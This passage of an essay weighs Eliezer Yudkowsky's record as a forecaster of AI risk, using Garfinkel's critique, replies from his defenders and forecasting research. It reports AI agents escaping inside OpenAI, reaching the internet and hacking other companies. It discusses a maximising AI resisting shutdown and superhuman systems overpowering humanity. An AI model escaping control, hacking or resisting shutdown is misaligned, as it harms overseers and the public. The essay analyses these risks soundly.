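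The technology never arrived, so nobody found out how deadly it would be. The failed prediction is therefore direct evidence against Yudkowsky's date, but only indirect evidence against his sense of how dangerous a technology will be once it exists, and his near-certainty in 2022 was mainly about the danger. Garfinkel can still reply that the young Yudkowsky expected extinction within about a decade, and that someone who predicts the end of the world by a certain year needs to be right about the year too. But the parallel between the two predictions is looser than Garfinkel suggests, and a factor of four in the example may be too high.

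### Youth

Yudkowsky's age at the time is a separate reason to give his early errors less weight. A person's thinking can change a great deal between seventeen and forty, even if he never renounces his earlier views.

Habryka, who had compared the nanotechnology prediction to a high-school essay, added that critics could quote Yudkowsky's youthful opinions only because Yudkowsky "was virtuous and wrote them down". This is a fair point about comparing Yudkowsky with other people, since most people's teenage forecasts are lost.

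A commenter objected that "barely 20" isn't high-school age. Many twenty-year-olds are in their third year at university, and effective altruists take plenty of students seriously. Habryka admitted that he had mixed up the American and German school systems. Garfinkel also thought twenty was not all that young. He knew many people in their early twenties and expected their current ways of thinking to predict their later ones, even though their work would improve.

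Garfinkel pointed to the institute that Yudkowsky helped to found. He also argued that people pick up most such opinions casually from others, whereas Yudkowsky had formed an unusual view of his own after a lot of thought. This undermines the comparison with a school essay, because it shows that the prediction was serious forecasting and so a fair sample of how Yudkowsky forecast at the time. But it doesn't show how well a person's forecasting at twenty predicts his forecasting at forty, and neither side offered evidence about that.

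Garfinkel also had a practical reason for using old examples. Predictions about the path to a major technology can take decades to come true or fail, so most of the ones that people can judge clearly today are old. That explains why he went back so far, but the shortage of newer examples doesn't make the old ones stronger evidence.

In the invented example, allowing for youth reduces the factor of four. Suppose a failed prediction by someone so young is only twice as likely if he is still prone to such errors today as if he isn't. The failure then raises the probability that he is still prone to them from 0.30 to 0.46, instead of 0.63. A bare disavowal lowers it to 0.42, and a specific diagnosis with changed behaviour lowers it to 0.22, which is below the original 0.30. So a reader who makes a large allowance for youth can reasonably end up trusting Yudkowsky more because of how he dealt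 with his errors, but only if his behaviour has changed.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped lead a large grantmaking organisation, made a fuller admission. He too had to reverse a public position on AI risk, and he described how it happened in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016).

Karnofsky first heard Yudkowsky's ideas in 2007. He found them fascinating and could see no reason why a powerful AI would share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, and he took this to mean that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to state. In 2012 he published a long critique that included his best guess at the missing counterargument, which was that future AI might work as a "tool" that people consult rather than an "agent" that pursues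 goals by itself.

Karnofsky began to doubt his guess that there were hidden counterarguments to MIRI's concerns after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in those concerns but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which had a message much like MIRI's. Karnofsky says he would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it drew a good deal of praise, at least one mainstream researcher agreed with its central worry, and none of the critics he read used the argument about tools and agents. After a conference in early 2015 he concluded that his guess had been "falsified".

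He traced the mistake to the assumption that every important topic has a community of credentialed experts who have already thought it through. He decided that no such community existed for risks from advanced AI. He said he would be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence against an argument, and would spend more time investigating ideas that sounded "wacky". He had also begun to act on his new view, and in 2015 his organisation helped to fund a programme of research grants on AI safety.

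This is very close to the post that Garfinkel looked for from Yudkowsky and couldn't find. Karnofsky says what he expected, what happened, which rule of thumb misled him and what he replaced it with. He is also selective about what he retracts. One of his early reasons for doubting MIRI was that its staff seemed to think they might build a human-level AI themselves, well ahead of anyone else, and he doesn't say he was wrong to find that unrealistic. Yudkowsky's website notice, by contrast, disowns everything up to a certain year.

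Garfinkel thought Karnofsky's account could count as positive evidence about Karnofsky's future judgment. He also said that people who first dismiss a view and later accept it give at least a little evidence of open-mindedness, which pioneers who held the view all along have had less chance to give.

However, Karnofsky was moving towards the opinion of people he increasingly liked and worked with, which makes an error easier to admit. His error, being too slow to take a strange idea seriously, was also the opposite of the one Garfinkel attributes to Yudkowsky, and a person who corrects it could become too trusting of strange ideas. He could check his prediction about how researchers would receive a book, but nobody can yet check his new estimate of the danger.

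The writer Gwern Branwen cited Karnofsky's conversion in Yudkowsky's favour, since a prominent sceptic had ended up funding work on the problem Yudkowsky had raised. Garfinkel agreed that this counted for something, but he didn't think it was a reason to defer more to Yudkowsky's risk estimates than to Karnofsky's.

### Do people who revise their beliefs forecast better?

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency between 2011 and 2015. The participants gave probabilities for 481 geopolitical questions, which were typically open for about three months, and could change their answers at any time.

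The researchers scored them with the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question this is 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.5, and a confident forecast of the wrong answer scores close to 2. To avoid judging people's habits and accuracy on the same questions, the researchers split the questions in half at random and used how people revised their forecasts on one half to predict their accuracy on the other.

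Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and those who made large, infrequent ones scored about half a standard deviation worse. The average revision was 20 percentage points. With other habits held at the average, someone who moved about 10 points at a time had an expected Brier score of 0.33, against 0.39 for someone who moved about 31 (lower is better). Forecasters who often re-entered their existing forecast did slightly worse, which fits Habryka's view that stubbornly holding to a position is a bad sign.

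But small revisions seem to have been mainly a sign of skill, not a cause of it. People who made them tended to forecast better from the start, so they had less to correct. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the results as though everyone's revisions had been 20 to 30% larger, average scores improved by only 0.3%. People who revised often, however, started out no more accurate than others and became more accurate as a question went on.

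The study also gives some evidence that people can learn to forecast better. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training, which improved accuracy by roughly 8 to 10%. They reported in Scientific American that the trained group also later revised their forecasts in smaller and more frequent steps. The training covered, among other things, how to find a set of similar past cases and work out how often the event in question had occurred. That skill would have been useful to someone guessing when nanotechnology would arrive, but Yudkowsky doesn't mention it in his account of his own mistakes.

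These results are hard to apply to a single public renunciation. The participants adjusted probabilities on open questions and could see their scores throughout the season, whereas Yudkowsky gave up a whole outlook over several years, on questions that took a decade or two to settle. His renunciation looks more like a large, infrequent revision than a small, frequent one, but it would be unfair to mark him down for that, because a person whose first view was badly wrong needs a large correction.

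Yudkowsky recommends small steps in ordinary cases. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he advises readers who find a little contrary evidence to "shift your belief downward a little" and wait for more. Yet in the Coming of Age essays he regrets retreating so gradually from his early view of morality. The regret is compatible with the advice, because a person who changes a probability in small steps still has to ask at each step whether his plans make sense, which the young Yudkowsky failed to do.

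None of this measures how admitting an error affects a person's reputation. Readers may well think better of someone who admits mistakes, but that doesn't make his forecasts more accurate.

The result most relevant to the dispute with Garfinkel may be that past accuracy had about five times the predictive weight of how often people revised. Habits of revision and training together explained about 28% of the variation in accuracy, and adding people's accuracy on the other half of the questions raised the figure to 57%. Atanasov and colleagues suggest using habits of revision where a track record is missing, for example on questions about disruptive technologies that won't be settled for years. Forecasts that Yudkowsky made after his renunciation, and that events have since settled, would be better evidence than the renunciation.

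## Whether his later forecasts show that he learned

Yudkowsky says he stopped and rethought everything in late 2002, so if he learned from his early errors, his forecasts after that date should be better. Most of them are hard to score because they concern machines that nobody has built yet. Garfinkel chose three that he admitted were disputable, and argued that Yudkowsky was much more confident in them than his reasons justified.

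### The debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008, the same year as the Coming of Age essays, Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive. He imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team of programmers would combine some deep insights of their own with published work and write a program clever enough to rewrite its own code. The program would get better at rewriting itself and soon surpass everyone. Hanson thought this underrated the importance of computing power and "content", roughly what we would now call data.

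Garfinkel lists Yudkowsky's main reasons in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. A person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte. The brain doesn't look very complicated compared with an operating system. Chimpanzees have mostly the same brain architecture as humans but no science, so a small change in design can make an enormous difference. And natural selection, a very simple process, produced the human mind.

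Garfinkel finds these reasons weak. Even if the genome shows that about ten million lines of code are enough for a program that can learn whatever a person can, the program might still need a vast amount of computing power to do the learning. The length of the code therefore doesn't show whether code or computing power is the scarce ingredient. AI since 2008 has relied heavily on computing power. Its main method, deep learning, trains large networks on huge amounts of data, and companies have made much of their progress by spending more on computing.

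Garfinkel overstates one point when he says Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. In the passage Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky says that figure "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end, once the AI has nanotechnology, and he allows "some number of years" to get the AI to a critical point. Garfinkel rightly answers that the forecast is still extreme if one halves the number and adds a delay, but it is less extreme than his main text suggests.

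Yudkowsky has claimed that he came off better than Hanson. Gwern Branwen agrees, and was amazed that anyone could think a decade of deep learning had vindicated Hanson. Modern systems use simple, general designs that fit in a few dozen lines of code, whereas Hanson had favoured many small models, each built for its own problem. Hanson had also praised CYC, a long project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end. But Branwen also describes modern AI as using enormously more computing power, which the team in the basement was supposed to do without.

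Habryka at first cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has often argued with Yudkowsky, as saying that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano replied that he had said this about Hanson's dates for AI, but had also listed several ways in which the world looked more like Hanson's predictions, especially on whether progress would be gradual and spread across many developers. Christiano mostly agreed with Garfinkel about this example, and Habryka amended his comment.

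Bensinger made the most useful concession, agreeing that Yudkowsky loses credit, compared with researchers such as Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, for not predicting the enormous success of deep learning. He thought Yudkowsky had given too much probability to a clean, understandable route to AI and too little to a messy one that relies on brute force, and so had underestimated the computing power required and overestimated the importance of self-improvement. Bensinger still expected a large, sharp jump in ability, and he didn't think Hanson had gained credit from Yudkowsky's mistake.

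The best evidence that Yudkowsky's old habits outlived the renunciation is that in 2008 he still thought a very small team with the right theory could build a superhuman machine. He had believed this in 2001 too, though by 2008 he no longer thought his own theory was the right one. Bensinger attributes this view partly to Yudkowsky's low opinion of the AI field and of elites generally, and says Yudkowsky later revised his opinion of elites.

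### Early risk arguments and coherence

Garfinkel's next example is from the early 2010s, when Yudkowsky, by his own recollection, put the probability of doom "around the 50% range". Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had gaps too large to justify that figure, especially about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to vastly more. A takeoff lasting a week might let a single system overpower everyone before anybody could react, whereas one lasting decades would give people time to notice faults and fix them.

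Habryka replied that he couldn't remember anyone making a fast takeoff a necessary premise, and that it hardly matters whether the change takes one week or four years. Garfinkel then quoted a list of premises that Yudkowsky had put to the economist Bryan Caplan in 2016, which included "rapid capability gain and large capability differences". They disagreed less than it first seemed, because Habryka accepted that a takeoff of between a week and ten years was a core premise and said that hardly anyone in the field expected a longer one.

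In his later reflections Garfinkel narrowed the charge. He said that in the 2000s nobody had yet answered various possible arguments for a slow takeoff, and that when people published such arguments, several researchers changed their minds. That is decent evidence that the original case was incomplete. Bensinger disagreed because he thought the historical power of intelligence and the many known flaws in human thinking had always justified high confidence in a fast takeoff, even without the newer debate. Still, 50% is a strange figure for someone who supposedly regarded his arguments as nearly decisive, and Garfinkel relies here mostly on the tone of Yudkowsky's writing.

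The last example is about coherence arguments, which start from theorems about consistent choice. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit he started with and less money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles follow a few consistency rules acts as if he were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. In 2016 Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind central to an introduction to AI risk. A listener could easily take it to mean that an advanced AI will be too clever to be inconsistent and so will act like a maximiser, and that a maximiser of almost anything will seek resources and resist being switched off.

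Rohin Shah, whom Garfinkel cited, had objected to that chain of reasoning because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A machine that only twitches is consistent if each twitch raises its score, but it isn't dangerous. Shah then joined the thread and offered a better version of the argument. People will build AI to get things done, which usually takes beliefs about the world and goals to pursue, so AI systems will probably have goals, and those goals could be bad. He was more sympathetic to this version, though much less so than Yudkowsky, and thought the 2016 talk might have been a compressed form of it. Habryka said that Yudkowsky had never argued for the faulty version. The example shouldn't count for much, since Garfinkel himself considered dropping it.

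A commenter added a case from outside AI, Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics was "an obvious fact" to anyone who understood the basics. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. The claim sounds overconfident because physicists disagree about the interpretation, but a former professional physicist in the thread thought Yudkowsky was right and deserved credit for saying so firmly. No experiment has settled the question, so the case shows how confidently he writes more than how accurate he is.

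### Habryka's dilemma

Habryka replied to the charge that Yudkowsky never acknowledged his mixed record by arguing that a critic can't both call Yudkowsky's later views wrong and blame him for not retracting them. Yudkowsky still holds those views, so it would be dishonest for him to call them mistakes.

This mostly answers the charge of silence, but it doesn't answer the charge of overconfidence. Suppose someone looks at a single photograph of a bridge in 2008 and says he is 99% sure it will collapse by 2050. The bridge is still standing, and he still expects it to fall. He has nothing to retract, and nobody can yet say he was wrong, but he never had grounds for 99%. Garfinkel made this kind of complaint about the later examples, and the only way to answer it is to defend the reasons Yudkowsky had at the time.

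The dilemma also assumes that each view must be accepted or rejected whole. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump, by a small team, with little computing power. He could consistently still expect the jump while admitting that he was wrong about computing power, as Bensinger admitted for him. Yudkowsky has made a partial admission himself. He credited Demis Hassabis with correctly predicting that deep learning would work at all, and Amodei with predicting that "stacking more layers" would lead to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In the same comment, however, he claimed to have done better than Hanson.

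### Longer timelines, then no dates

Yudkowsky's defenders have a stronger case on his predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. Bensinger suspects that in 2010 or 2014 Yudkowsky expected it later than most effective altruists who were worried about AI. For example, he had expected computers to take longer to master the board game Go than his fellow researcher Carl Shulman did. In those years, MIRI usually argued that the risk was high because making AI safe would take a long time, not because AI was about to arrive.

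This is a colleague's recollection. If it is right, it is a real change from 2001 and counts against the idea that Yudkowsky always expects disaster soon. But the change didn't make him more accurate, because deep learning was advancing quickly during the years when he had become more patient. A DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

Later he avoided naming any dates for advanced AI. In a passage quoted in Jotto's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), he calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and says he is afraid that any probabilities he put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions". He also worries about the effect on people's mental health. He concedes, however, that his behaviour seems to imply a median date "well before 2050".

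A sympathetic reader will think that Yudkowsky learned from his errors here. He had made dated forecasts in 1996, 1999 and 2001, and had concluded that calling a forecast a "best guess" does not excuse it. Someone who finds that he is bad at predicting dates may reasonably stop trying.

Jotto compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who predicts a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and claims to have been right whenever the market falls. To earn a reputation as a forecaster, Jotto argued, a person has to publish predictions in advance, word them so that people can agree on whether they came true, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky did none of this on the forecasting site Metaculus, yet he mocked its users for slowly moving their forecasts in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that a better reasoner would have taken six years earlier.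 He would have to test his intuitions to find out whether they really are better than his stated probabilities, and people get better at stating probabilities with practice.

Jotto is right about the boasting, because declining to forecast is no longer modest when you also claim to be ahead of those who do. Yudkowsky had advised Christiano to build a reputation by saying what he found "bold and predictable about the next 5 years", which is good advice for Yudkowsky too. But Jotto's standard also weakens Garfinkel's case, since hardly any of the forecasts on Garfinkel's list meet it. When a defender of Yudkowsky complained that Jotto had nevertheless promoted Garfinkel's post, Jotto agreed that the post wasn't a real forecasting record either.

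A good forecasting record on other subjects may also be a poor guide to accuracy on AI. Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. So Jotto's advice that good general forecasters should study AI looks less promising than it did in 2022, and his advice that AI experts should start recording forecasts looks better.

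Jotto gave Yudkowsky credit for making bets, and one of them has since been settled. In early 2022 he and Christiano compared probabilities that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano about 8%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard. Yudkowsky had given this outcome twice the probability that Christiano did, so it favours him by two to one. This is modest evidence, since neither of them thought the outcome likely, but he did make a numerical prediction about AI against a strong opponent.

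### His risk statements in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A month earlier, Yudkowsky had put his name to *The Problem*, a shorter statement by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025). They wrote that they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. They also wrote that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

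The dates here are much more cautious than those of 2001. They still lack probabilities, but they cover about twenty years and allow for surprise at the far end. The claim about extinction is no more cautious than before, though it is now conditional. MIRI likewise told donors in 2025 that the default outcome is lethal but that the situation "is not hopeless", because people can still prevent anyone from building such a machine.

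It is hard to say what probability Yudkowsky would give for doom. In the 2022 thread, one commenter guessed about 95%, and complained that the figures Yudkowsky quotes, such as 99.99% for doom "without miracles", leave out the possibility that he is too pessimistic. In 2025, Currier reposted a review of the book on a copyright blog. The reviewer puts Yudkowsky's estimate "north of 99%" and contrasts it with a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median probability for extremely bad outcomes such as extinction was 5%, or 9% among those who had thought about the question a good deal.

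People closer to Yudkowsky's concerns have become more worried, but few go as far as he does. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gave "maybe 20%" to being dead, enslaved or caught up in the resulting chaos within a year. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. These people give both a period and a probability, so events can count against their forecasts. Soares also gives a period. He told Tech Times UK, in *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026), that AI could cause human extinction within a decade, and that he hadn't paid into his retirement account for the past ten years.

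Readers of the book disagree about its authors' foresight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a review that shares the book's title, admits that they saw further ahead than he did and gives their views more weight because of it. But a large part of him "screams out that there must be practical bottlenecks" to an AI transforming the planet in hours or days. Yudkowsky once convinced the programmer geohot (2026), who wrote *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, that AI would rapidly improve itself. Geohot now deals with supply chains, wrong parts and the three months it takes to make a chip, and points out that there is "still no hard takeoff".

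### The old forecasts against present AI

Garfinkel wrote before ChatGPT, and some of the forecasts look different today. In a post for the first anniversary of the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall that AI agents became able to do software tasks that take hours in 2025, and that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack at the level of a nation state. Anyone who told Yudkowsky in 2001 that such machines were a century away was much further off than he was.

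The path to current AI has been less like the one Yudkowsky described. Todd names four drivers of recent progress: the initial training of large models, further training by reward, more computing while a model works on its answer, and software that lets it act as an agent. These depend heavily on computing power and data, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's AI in a box in a basement. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Wennerberg cites, expects that an AI will match an employee of an AI company in 2027 and that people could then use it to improve itself. If that happens, Yudkowsky's emphasis on self-improvement will look better than it did in 2022.

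A commenter on Garfinkel's post defended even Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate that a self-improving AI would arrive in 2020. The commenter argued that someone with that median probably saw about a 30% chance of it arriving in the 2020s, while almost everyone else would have said 0 or 1%. By that standard, Yudkowsky was much closer to the truth than his contemporaries.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the date as absurd, but the 30% is the commenter's number, not Yudkowsky's. No such machine had arrived by 2020, or by the end of 2026. Most people in 1999 had never thought about the question, so they are easy to beat. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had thought about it, and that year he predicted machines of human ability by 2029, which now looks at least as good as Yudkowsky's forecast. Yudkowsky based his date on faith in methods he later rejected, and he gave it alongside a prediction of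 "nanowar" before 2015.

Rapid progress bears on only part of his present claim. The probability that AI causes extinction is

P(someone builds superhuman AI) × P(extinction, if they do).

Suppose that in 2022 someone put these two probabilities at 50% and 8%, for a total risk of 4%. If recent progress convinces her that superhuman AI is certain, the risk doubles to 8%. She would have to raise the second number to get near Yudkowsky's estimate, and the length of the tasks that an AI can finish is only weak evidence about that number. It is relevant because fast progress leaves less time for safety research. But a reviewer at Lawfare was right that the book leaves open how hard it is to align AI, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

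In their anniversary post, Yudkowsky and colleagues recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents support Yudkowsky's long-standing warning that developers wouldn't be able to make AI reliably do what they want. They are weaker evidence that everyone will die, since the agents did limited damage and people found out. He can reply that a much more capable system wouldn't get caught, and nobody can test that safely.

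This is why Barnett and colleagues called their essay on the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have an interest in the matter, since critics accuse their AI company of helping to destroy the world, but their complaint has some merit. Yudkowsky has, however, bet Caplan that misaligned AI will wipe out humanity by 1 January 2030. Caplan paid him in advance, and Yudkowsky must pay back more if it hasn't happened by then. If he loses, that will count against very short timelines, but he could still say that nobody had yet built the kind of AI he warned about.
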